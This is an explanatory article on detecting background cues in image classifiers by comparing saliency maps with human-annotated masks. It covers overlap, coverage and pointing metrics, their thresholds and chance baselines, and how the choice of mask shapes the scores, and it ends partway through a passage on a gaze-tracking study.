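# Comparing human and model explanations to detect background cues in image classifiers before deployment

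## How can an accurate image classifier be relying on the background?

Comparing human and model explanations is a way to check an image classifier before it goes into use. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" and "husky" or "fracture" and "no fracture". For each of many pictures, the check compares the region that mattered most to the model's decision with the region that people consider relevant to the label. If the two regions are often in different places, the model may be relying on something other than what it is supposed to recognise, even if almost all of its answers are right.

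This can happen because of how developers train and test these models. Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A developer gathers labeled images and runs a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts those numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, summed over all the training images. The loss doesn't depend on which part of an image the model used. If snow predicts the label "wolf" in the training images, using the snow lowers the loss just as well as using the muzzle, and if snow is the easier pattern to pick up, the model tends to learn that instead.

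Before training, the developer sets aside some of the images, and afterwards counts how often the model labels them correctly. This test accuracy is a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised its training images, but it doesn't detect reliance on a cue found throughout the collection, because the test images come from that collection too.

### Why the test set repeats the cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In this dataset, the moons happen to be smaller than the stars, and each category tends to appear in its own part of the frame. A network can therefore solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules also work on a test set from the same source, so the test score can't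 show which rule the network learned. People typically go by shape, but a standard fully connected network learned to use location. Distinguishing the rules requires test images that differ systematically from the training images. For instance, randomising the sizes makes pixel counting fail.

Suppose that 95% of the wolf photos in a collection have snow in them and 95% of the husky photos have none. The rule "snow means wolf" is then right 95% of the time on the training photos, and about 95% of the time on test photos from the same collection. In a place with as many wolves as huskies, where snow is equally common behind both, the same rule is right only half the time.

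Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. One of the words it used was "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the "Atheism" class. A second version, trained without many features of this sort, reached only 88.6%. On web pages about religion from outside the newsgroups, however, the original model scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on those pages.

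Before the final test, developers usually use another part of the collection, the validation set, to choose settings and compare candidate models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the validation set often contains the same misleading correlation. It can contain so few images that break the pattern, such as a wolf on grass, that the choice between models becomes unreliable too.

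### Scenery, nearby objects and artefacts

A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no meaningful connection to the task. This definition follows Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, who add that deciding whether a feature is spurious takes domain expertise. Rails under a streetcar are a hard case because streetcars do run on rails. A spurious cue that lies outside the object or region to be classified is a background cue. Many papers instead use the terms "shortcut" or "Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

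Scenery is a familiar background cue, and the standard example is snow behind wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an existing network. They chose the 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which image regions drove each prediction, three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

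The researchers built this bad classifier on purpose, which later summaries tend to leave out. The study is decent evidence that explanations help people notice a cue as conspicuous as snow, but it doesn't show how often classifiers pick up such cues from ordinary training data.

A classifier can rely on other objects in the picture as well as on scenery. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) examines an off-the-shelf network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories. The network correctly labelled one photo "snowmobile", but the region that mattered was a helmet. Helmets and snowmobiles often appear together in photographs, and a model that needs the helmet will presumably do badly on a parked snowmobile with no rider. The paper treats this single photo as a lead, because someone would have to check more photos of snowmobiles and helmets to find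 out whether the model really depends on the pairing.

Artefacts, the traces of how somebody collected or processed the images, are harder to spot because people have little reason to look for them. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a fracture above a random image without one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss. On an ordinary test set it scored 0.78. The team then assembled test sets in which the fracture-free images increasingly resembled the fracture images in other respects:

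| What the team balanced between fracture and non-fracture images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and gender | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient variables and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

Once the hospital variables no longer predicted the answer, the model did no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues, like others, cite this as a model that relied on scanner type. That is plausible, since a network trained to recognise the scanner model from the X-ray did so with an AUC of 1.00, but the experiment balanced several hospital variables together, so it cannot show that scanner type was responsible. Such dependence is not inevitable. When Badgeley and colleagues put another group's hip-fracture model through a similar test, with fewer variables to balance, its AUC stayed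 at 0.99. This may be partly because that model first crops the X-ray to the hip joint. A scanner can also leave traces across the whole image, including the bone, and such traces are artefacts but not background cues.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

These examples are old for this field, and general-purpose models have since taken over much of what people once trained image classifiers to do. Small single-task classifiers are still used where reliability requirements are strict. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues name medicine and manufacturing, and say small models are used there because they need little computing power and many methods exist for explaining their outputs. They state this as a premise and give no count of systems in use. Their experiments include a knee X-ray classifier that had learned to rely on a hospital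 tag in the corner of the image.

Delzer and Bender also describe the problem as current, especially in medical imaging, where training data are scarce and come from varying equipment. Their examples draw on earlier work, including a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, and they deliberately created the spurious correlations for their own tests. The recent papers therefore show that networks still readily learn such cues when the data contain them, but neither paper measures how often that happens.

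Large vision-language models, which take an image together with a question and reply in text, might seem to escape the problem because they learn from vast and varied collections. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this. They started from the errors of one strong model and worked backwards to the cue:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
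2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious cue could explain, and what the cue might be. That left 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194 they generated two sets of ten synthetic images, one with the suspected cue and one without, keeping the right answer the same. If the question was whether the weather is sunny, for example, one set would include an umbrella and the other would not.
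4. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

The procedure yielded 124 cues, each with its original question and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. Yang and colleagues ran 15 models on them. The best score on the 124 original questions was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. Two open models tied for that score, and the best closed model reached 37.1%. The same 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

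The below-chance result is less bad than it sounds. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is low because the researchers selected questions it had already failed, and other models probably make some of the same mistakes. The synthetic images are a fairer test, though selection affected them too. On those images the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, against 82.0% on ordinary questions. The 124 confirmed cases are about 0.2% of the questions the team began with, but this figure doesn't estimate how common the fault is. Many of the cues are also not background cues. The largest category, at 37.1%, covers errors in which the most eye-catching object in the scene biased the answer towards itself, and another 33.1% involve objects that usually occur together.

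Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat: GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions in that experiment. Further training on the synthetic images helped far more. It raised the accuracy of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from that training, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' normal performance depends partly on shortcuts. They may be right, but the training could also have taught the model to avoid obvious answers, because the obvious answer to every training question was wrong. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the figures show that scale and variety of data had not removed the problem by then, but they do not describe the models of late 2026.

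### Saliency maps, and why a few are not enough

If accuracy cannot reveal the cue, one has to look at what the model is using. The usual tool is a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score estimating how much it mattered to the decision. Shown as a heat map over the photo, it might highlight the wolf's head or the snow. Three methods for producing these maps recur in the literature comparing them with human judgement.

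*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced Vanilla Gradients. The model's score S for a class is a complicated function of the image I, but near any particular image it is approximately linear, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, so it marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

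In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) work further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid's cells, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe), and software stretches it to the size of the photo.

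LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients make up the explanation.

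A gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in pixels, while LIME measures how it responds when whole patches are removed, so their maps for the same photo may disagree. Researchers also dispute how faithfully any such map shows what the model used.

Even a trustworthy map explains the model's decision on only one photo. Boggust and colleagues write that analysts must either go through every map by hand, which is seldom feasible, or look at a handful chosen ad hoc. A handful can hide a cue or make it look more important than it is. If a cue drives 3% of a model's decisions, an analyst who looks at 20 random maps has a 54% chance of seeing no trace of it (0.97 to the twentieth power). But an analyst who already suspects the snow can go through a few hundred maps until one highlights it, and put that one in the report.

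Ribeiro and colleagues saw this difficulty early and proposed that software choose a small, varied set of explanations for a person to read. This worked for text because the same word appears in many documents, so the software can count how often it matters. A patch of one photo has no such match in other photos, and they left images for later work. Human annotation provides a measure that works across images. If people have marked the relevant pixels in every image, a computer can compare each saliency map with its human mask. It can measure how much the two regions overlap, or check whether the map's highest point falls inside the mask, and then average the results over the dataset. It can also sort the images so that an analyst first reviews those where the model and people disagree most.

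## How is a model's explanation compared with a human's and turned into a score?

A program can't compare a saliency map with a human mask until both are in the same form. The mask is a yes-or-no grid, in which each pixel either counts as relevant to the label or doesn't. The map holds a number for every pixel, and often three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, set out a way to get from these to one score for a whole dataset:

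1. Obtain a human mask for each image, for instance from a box that annotators have drawn around the object.
2. Compute a saliency map for the model's decision on that image.
3. Add up the three colour values at each pixel, so that every pixel has one score.
4. Mark every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold. These pixels form the salient region.
5. Compare the salient region with the mask, which gives one number for the image.
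6. Average that number over all the images.

The second step requires choosing a class, because a saliency map explains the model's output for one class. Researchers who test how well a saliency method locates objects usually choose the labeled class. In their experiments with faces, Bang and colleagues choose the class the model predicted, which makes more sense when the aim is to explain the model's decision. Wrong predictions then need separate treatment. If the label is "moped" and the model predicts "church", the program compares the pixels that mattered for "church" with the outline of the moped, and the match will almost always be poor.

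Adding up a pixel's gradients across the colours can also go wrong, because a positive gradient for red and a negative one for blue can cancel out. Taking absolute values first, as Boggust and colleagues do, prevents this. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) instead keeps the largest absolute value of the three colours, and reports that averaging them gave worse results.

### Overlap and the two kinds of coverage

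Boggust and colleagues' method, Shared Interest, compares the two regions in three ways. Let G be the set of pixels in the human mask and S the set of salient pixels. G ∩ S contains the pixels in both sets, G ∪ S contains those in at least one, and vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a set, so |G| is the number of pixels in G.

- Overlap (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
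- Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Overlap is the strictest, reaching 1 only if the two regions are identical. Ground truth coverage, or recall, is the share of the human mask that is salient. It reaches 1 if the salient region contains the whole mask, even if it also contains a lot of background. Saliency coverage, or precision, is the share of the salient region that lies inside the mask. It reaches 1 if nothing outside the mask is salient, even if the salient region covers only a small part of the object.

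Suppose a 100-pixel image has a human mask of 20 pixels and a salient region of 25 pixels, and the two share 5 pixels. Together they cover 20 + 25 − 5 = 40 pixels, so the overlap is 5/40 = 0.125. Ground truth coverage is 5/20 = 0.25, and saliency coverage is 5/25 = 0.20.

The three numbers are tied together by a simple identity:

1/overlap = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1

In the example this gives 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, and 1/8 is 0.125. Overlap can never be higher than the lower of the two coverages, so a low overlap can come from low coverage of either kind. Suppose a model relies only on a dog's face, which makes up 10% of the mask. Saliency coverage is then 1.00, but ground truth coverage and overlap are both 0.10. A model that relied mostly on the grass could get the same overlap. Saliency coverage is therefore the more direct measure for finding background cues, since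 a low value means that most of the salient region lies outside the mask.

### Why the threshold matters

For Vanilla Gradients, Bang and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the map's mean score. A threshold at the mean produced broad, unfocused regions, and one at two standard deviations above it sometimes left too few pixels to evaluate. Because the mean and standard deviation come from each image's own map, the threshold adapts to maps with generally high or low values.

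It also limits how large the salient region can get. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of numbers can lie k or more standard deviations above their mean. With a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean, the salient region can cover at most half of the image, and with a cutoff at two, at most a fifth. If the object fills the whole frame, the overlap therefore can't exceed 0.5, no matter which parts of the image the model used.

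For Grad-CAM, Bang and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose it after seeing that average saliency ranged from nearly zero to almost one across models. A fixed threshold is simple, but with that much variation it will produce salient regions of very different sizes. If a map has high values nearly everywhere, most of the image counts as salient, and ground truth coverage is high regardless of what the model relied on.

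A third option is to keep a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 25%. Boggust and colleagues warn that this makes the scores depend on object size, because a small salient region can't cover much of a large mask. They consider it acceptable when the masks are similar in size, as in standardised medical images.

For the same model and image, a stricter threshold can raise one measure and lower others. Suppose a mask has 20 pixels, and a loose threshold gives 25 salient pixels, 18 of them inside the mask. Saliency coverage is 0.72, ground truth coverage 0.90 and overlap 0.67. If a stricter threshold keeps only the top 10 pixels, all inside the mask, saliency coverage rises to 1.00, while ground truth coverage and overlap both fall to 0.50.

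No single threshold suits every saliency method either. In one experiment, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* used saliency maps from a single network to draw boxes around objects, and tuned the threshold for each method on separate images. The best threshold was five times the map's mean value for plain gradients, equal to the mean for a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and zero for one of the paper's own methods. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) deals with this by reporting each method's accuracy at its best threshold. That is fair when comparing methods for locating objects, but it would be a mistake in a search for background cues, because tuning the threshold until the salient region fits the object can hide the mismatch the analyst is looking for.

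It is safer to fix the threshold in advance and use it for every model. Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one thresholding rule. Scores can differ widely between saliency methods. Bang and colleagues found that average overlap for ImageNet classifiers ranged from 0 to 0.2 across 195 models with Vanilla Gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM across the 150 of those models that have convolutional layers. An average of 0.2 is therefore at the top of the Vanilla Gradients range but near the bottom of the Grad-CAM range.

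### Pointing hits

A pointing hit needs no threshold. The program finds the most salient pixel and scores the image 1 if that pixel lies inside the human mask and 0 if it doesn't.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced this test as the "Pointing Game" and used it to compare saliency methods. It assumed that the model was using the right object, so a miss counted against the saliency method. Bang and colleagues use the same test to judge the model, which requires assuming that the map is faithful. A low score alone can't show whether the map or the model is at fault.

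Papers differ in how much margin they allow around the object. The 2016 paper widens every mask by 15 pixels, because some of the methods it compares produce maps only 7 cells across. *There and Back Again* (2020) keeps that margin, while Bang and colleagues' formula has none. The margin makes a big difference for small objects. If it adds 15 pixels on every side, a 50 by 50 pixel square becomes 80 by 80, more than two and a half times the area. Anyone looking for cues right next to the object, such as the rails under a streetcar, would do better without the margin.

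Bang and colleagues report both measures because they fail in different ways. Overlap penalises a model that uses only part of the object, which the pointing measure doesn't do. But the pointing measure depends on one pixel, so a single noisy value can turn a hit into a miss while barely changing the overlap. The two measures gave similar rankings of the study's ImageNet models, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order.

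The agreement is much less reliable in other settings. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, computed both measures on eight datasets. With one network, the correlation between them ranged from 0.09 to 0.85 depending on the saliency method. With Grad-CAM, the same network had an average overlap of 0.12 and a pointing score of 0.70 on security X-rays, but 0.50 and 0.22 on photos of everyday objects. Saliency coverage is never lower than overlap, so in the everyday photos at least about half of the salient region, on average, must have been inside the mask. It is odd, then, that the highest point was usually outside it. A developer who got such a result should look at the maps before relying on either number.

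Another measure uses every pixel and needs no threshold. It divides the total saliency inside the mask by the total saliency in the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, calls it the "energy-based pointing game". This is saliency coverage with each pixel weighted by its score, so a few extreme values can dominate the sum. If 9,990 pixels have a score of 1 and ten have a score of 1,000, those ten make up about half of the total. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected the measure for this reason, after finding that basic gradient maps scored best on one network because of a few extreme pixels.

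### What would a random map score?

The saliency coverage of 0.20 in the worked example means that a fifth of the salient region was on the object. Pixels scattered at random would have scored about as well, because the mask also fills a fifth of the image.

To derive the chance level, let the image have n pixels, of which g are in the human mask and s are salient. If the salient pixels fall at random, each has a probability of g/n of landing inside the mask. The expected number of shared pixels is therefore s × g/n, which is 25 × 20/100 = 5 in the example. Putting this number into the formulas gives the chance level of each measure:

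| Measure | Chance level | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency coverage | g/n | 0.20 |
| Ground truth coverage | s/n | 0.25 |
| Overlap | about gs / (n(g + s) − gs) | 0.125 |
| Pointing hit | g/n | 0.20 |

The example's three scores are all exactly at chance. (The formula for overlap is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't quite the ratio of the averages.)

This is why raw scores for large and small objects aren't comparable. Suppose a bus fills 60% of one photo and a bird fills 5% of another, and that saliency coverage is 0.70 for the bus and 0.40 for the bird. The bus has the higher score, but random pixels would have scored 0.60 on the bus and 0.05 on the bird. One simple correction is to subtract the chance level and divide by the most that anyone could gain over it:

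corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The bus now gets 0.25 and the bird 0.37, so the match is better for the bird.

The highest possible overlap score also depends on the size of the mask. If a quarter of each photo is salient, chance overlap is about 0.21 for the bus and 0.04 for the bird. The best possible overlap is 0.42 for the bus, because a salient region of 25% can't fill a mask of 60%. It is 0.20 for the bird, because most of the salient region has to fall outside such a small mask. An overlap of 0.20 is therefore the best possible score for the bird but slightly worse than chance for the bus.

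Bang and colleagues reported a size effect of this kind when they scored three smile classifiers against masks of different facial regions. For all three classifiers, the most salient pixel was on the skin in more than 99% of the images and on the eyes in fewer than 3%. They attribute this mainly to the size of the regions, and note that the skin mask also includes smaller regions such as the mouth. These figures therefore don't show that the models rely more on skin than on eyes.

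The chance level also helps in interpreting low scores. If a mask fills 20% of the image, a map unrelated to the object would be expected to have a saliency coverage of 0.20. A saliency coverage of 0.02 over many images means that the salient region overlaps the object far less than it would by chance, which is much stronger evidence that something in the background matters.

Random scatter is a lenient standard, however, because people tend to put the subject in the middle of the photo. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* includes a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. On 4,952 test photos from the PASCAL VOC dataset, this baseline scored 69.5%. Gradient maps from the VGG16 network scored 76.0%, and one saliency method on another network scored 68.1%, below the baseline. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also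 reports surprisingly high accuracy for this baseline. So we may learn very little about a model from a pointing score of 70% if the objects are large and central.

A developer can estimate a more realistic baseline by scoring each saliency map against the human mask of a different, randomly chosen image. This preserves patterns in how the photos were taken and how the saliency method produces maps, and removes only the link between each map and its own image. The baseline is less informative when the relevant region is in about the same place in every image. In chest X-rays, for example, the lungs barely change position, so even a faithful map of a good model will score nearly as well against the wrong patient's mask.

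Some researchers reduce the problem by selecting which images they use. *Restricting the Flow* uses only photos in which the object's box covers less than 33% of the image. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports separate results for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The centre baseline drops from 69.5% to 42.6% on this subset.

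Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, keep the target area constant instead. They combine four photos into a two-by-two mosaic, with two photos from the target class and two from other classes, and measure how much of the positive saliency falls on the target photos. The target photos fill half of the mosaic, so evenly spread saliency always scores 0.5. The score works for comparing saliency methods, but it can't reveal a background cue, because the whole target photo counts as correct, including its background.

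### The eight patterns of Shared Interest

The scores are more useful when the analyst also considers whether the prediction was right. Boggust and colleagues sorted the decisions of several models by score, browsed them, and found eight recurring patterns. The examples in the table are individual ImageNet photos from their paper.

| Scores | Where the salient region is | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong |
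|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | Almost exactly on the mask | Human aligned: nearly all of a trailer truck | Confuser: a moped, classified as "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | On a small part of the mask | Sufficient subset: only the tyre of a tractor | Insufficient subset: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart, classified as "whippet" |
| Low overlap | Mostly outside the mask | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped, classified as "church" |
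| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | On the mask and well beyond it | Context dependent: a streetcar and its rails | Context confusion: a trailer truck and the field beside it, classified as "harvester" |

Sufficient context is the pattern to check first for background cues, because the model gave the right answer while the salient region was mostly outside the object. The context dependent pattern is weaker evidence, because the object mattered too and a coarse method such as Grad-CAM can highlight pixels outside an object even when the model used only the object.

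Distractor and context confusion cases also involve pixels outside the mask, and they can show how a cue misleads the model. In the context confusion example, the model used the truck, but the field apparently led it to answer "harvester". A distractor case, however, may only reflect a poor label. The photo with the moped also contains a church, so a model that answers "church" because of the church has not relied on a spurious cue. Boggust and colleagues note that ImageNet has a known flaw of giving single labels to photos with several objects.

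The remaining patterns neither indicate reliance on the background nor rule it out. The mask is a box around the shopping cart, so it includes the dogs in the cart, and a model can rely on another object and still get a high saliency coverage.

Boggust and colleagues define sufficient context by low overlap alone, but overlap is also low when the salient region is a small part of the object. An analyst who retrieves every correct prediction with low overlap will therefore see object parts, such as tractor tyres and dogs' faces, mixed with context, such as helmets and snow. Sorting the results by saliency coverage, lowest first, puts the context cases at the top.

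"High" and "low" scores also have no fixed cut-offs. Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing them from the distribution of scores, because the distribution shifts with the saliency method and the threshold. But if an analyst calls the top quarter of scores high, a quarter of the images will have high scores even for a model that never uses the object. These cut-offs are fine for deciding which images to look at first, as when Boggust and colleagues took a dermatologist through a skin cancer classifier's decisions. To count how many of a model's decisions rely on the background, an analyst needs a cut-off fixed in advance and set relative to chance.

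### What the average gains and what it hides

Explanation alignment is the average of the image scores. If Aᵢ is the overlap or the pointing hit for image i, and there are N images, then

explanation alignment = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

With pointing hits, the score is the share of images in which the most salient pixel was inside the mask. Bang and colleagues propose reporting it next to accuracy to measure how often a model is right for the right reasons.

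Averaging over many images rules out cherry-picked maps and gives a much more stable score than a small sample does. If the true hit rate is 70%, a score from 20 images will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and a score from 2,000 images by about 1. Bang and colleagues also point out that one wrong saliency map has little effect on an average over thousands of images.

An average overlap score does not show how the individual scores are spread. An average of 0.40 could come from a model that scores 0.40 on every image, or from one that scores 0.80 on half of them and zero on the rest. The second model may well depend on a background cue whenever one is available. A histogram of the scores distinguishes the two models.

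A cue can also affect a single class. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* shows a photo in which the saliency map for "sink" peaked on the tap, and another in which the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. The paper attributes both to objects that usually appear together. If a dataset has 20 classes with 50 images each, and the hit rate is 90% in 19 classes but 10% for sinks, explanation alignment is 86%, which would not look alarming. Listing the score for each class would reveal this problem, but a cue that occurs in a few images of every class would still be hard to see.

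Comparing models by their average scores has a similar problem, since one model can have the higher average even if the order of the models changes from image to image. To check for this when ranking saliency methods, Fresz and colleagues rank the methods separately on each image and use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well these rankings agree. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for random ones. The same check would work for a ranking of models.

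Averaging only cancels errors that differ from image to image. Vanilla Gradients, for example, tends to produce rectangular blocks for transformers, which cut the image into patches, and smoother regions for convolutional networks. Adding images doesn't help because this difference occurs throughout the dataset, and Bang and colleagues conclude that the two types of network's scores are not directly comparable. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors in the human masks either. If every box around a wolf includes a strip of snow, a model that relies on that strip will get credit for it in every photo.

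## Which part of the image should count as the human explanation?

Every score in the comparison depends on the human masks, and most masks don't show what people used to recognise the image. In three of the eight datasets in their Saliency-Bench collection, Zhang and colleagues cut the object out of its background and use its outline as a proxy for a human explanation. This is reasonable for a photo of a cat, but nobody asked the annotators which parts of the image they used to recognise the cat.

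| Source of the mask | What people do | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Draw a rectangle around the object | Low, or nothing if the dataset comes with boxes | Includes background in the corners |
| Object outline | Trace the object's edge | More work per image than a box | Treats all parts of the object as equally relevant and all context as irrelevant |
| Expert outline | Specialists mark a nodule or tumour | High | Often missing for images with nothing to find |
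| Dataset metadata | Nothing new: a programmer derives a region from existing labels | Almost nothing | Reflects the programmer's assumption about what matters |
| Free selection | Draw around whatever they consider relevant | Several people per image | People may mark the object when they also used its surroundings |
| Mouse deblurring | Rub a blurred image to sharpen the parts they need | Several people per image | Also records places where people searched and found nothing |
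| Gaze | Look at the image while classifying it | An eye tracker and laboratory sessions | Faces and the centre of the image attract the eye even when irrelevant |

A bounding box is most misleading when it includes a lot of background. A triangular tent covers half of its box, and the rest may be trees. A model that relied only on the trees in the box's upper corners would have a saliency coverage of 1.00 against the box and 0 against the tent's outline.

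Expert outlines can't cover images that don't contain the object being outlined. In the lung-scan dataset in Saliency-Bench, radiologists outlined the nodules in 2,625 images, but the other 2,625 images have no nodule to outline. Comparing a model's explanations with these outlines therefore can't check how it arrives at "no nodule", and wouldn't reveal if a printed tag led it to that answer.

Metadata can be good enough when the relevant region is obvious. For their hair-colour experiment with smile classifiers, Bang and colleagues built a mouth region from the dataset's existing markers for the two corners of the mouth. For white digits on a black background, they used the bright pixels.

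### Asking people what is relevant

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, wanted masks that give more weight to a cat's face than to its tail. They asked ten crowd workers per image to outline the areas that best explained the object, then weighted each pixel by the number of workers who had selected it. Workers received $0.40 for a batch of 12 images, two of which were attention checks, so ten workers' outlines of one image cost about $0.40 before any platform fee. Pay averaged $10 an hour, which works out to about 12 seconds per image, including time spent on the instructions.

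The researchers then deleted every selected pixel outside the object's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands. This also deleted any context that workers had selected on purpose, so the masks can't show whether people consider the rails relevant to a streetcar. On 100 photos of cats and dogs, scores based on these masks had a correlation of 0.90 with scores based on plain outlines. Mohseni and colleagues emphasise that the two sets of scores still differ significantly. But for finding background cues, collecting the workers' selections seems to add little, since both kinds of mask exclude everything outside the animal.

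Another option is to skip the masks and ask people to rate the model's heat maps. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 people do this for the same photos. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.27 with the outline-based scores and 0.43 with those based on the weighted masks. People were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that included background, even though including background matters more for this purpose. Some of that leniency may be fair because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Each new model also needs new ratings, whereas masks can be reused.

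### Three smile classifiers and five masks

Bang and colleagues trained their three smile classifiers in the same way, and all three reached 92% to 93% accuracy. They then computed Grad-CAM maps and scored them against five regions of the face marked in an existing dataset. The table gives the share of images with a pointing hit in each region.

| Region used as the mask | Model A | Model B | Model C |
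|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 84.0% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| Nose | 2.0% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Eyes | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Hair | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skin | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

A developer who had only the mouth masks would keep model A and probably reject model B as badly misaligned. With only the nose masks, model A would look like the faulty one. With only the skin masks, the developer would have no reason to prefer either model.

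The skin scores are near 100% because the skin region is large and contains the mouth, nose and eyes. In the table, model A's peak was in one of these smaller regions in 86% of images, which leaves about 13% for the rest of the skin. Model B's peak was in one of them in 57% of images and elsewhere on the face, such as on a cheek, in about 43%. For model C, the rest of the skin accounts for about 30%. These differences disappear when the only mask is the skin.

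The ranking of the models by average overlap also depends on which region counts as the human explanation. Model A has the highest overlap with the mouth (0.31, against 0.02 for B and 0.15 for C) but the lowest with the skin (0.13, against 0.24 for B and 0.20 for C). Its salient region seems to be small and concentrated on the mouth, which keeps its overlap with the large skin mask low.

None of the five masks is wrong, but they test different things. The skin mask tests whether the model relies on the face at all, which is the test that matters for background cues. The result is reassuring, because the peak was almost never in the hair or the scenery. The mouth mask tests only whether the model relies on the mouth, and a low score need not indicate a fault, since people also recognise a smile by the cheeks and eyes. Bang and colleagues note that model B might be the better choice where people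 wear masks over their mouths. If the model had to read the emotions of people with facial paralysis, however, a developer might want it to use the mouth alone.

### When the whole scene is the evidence

With faces, people can at least name the parts that might matter. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, tested what happens when they can't. The team, at TU Dresden, chose 60 photos of three types:

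- objects (lighthouses and windmills), where one thing settles the category
- indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms), where the combination of objects does
- landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), where the category depends on the scene as a whole

Twenty-five people classified every photo three times. In the first round, they only pressed a key for the category while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the second, they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision, and in the third, they drew a polygon around the relevant area. The researchers combined all participants' data into one map per photo and task, then compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a convolutional network they had trained on 365 scene categories.

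They kept the top 5% of each map and computed the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two areas. Since both areas are 5% of the image, the score is the share of one region that lies inside the other. Two regions placed at random would score about 0.05.

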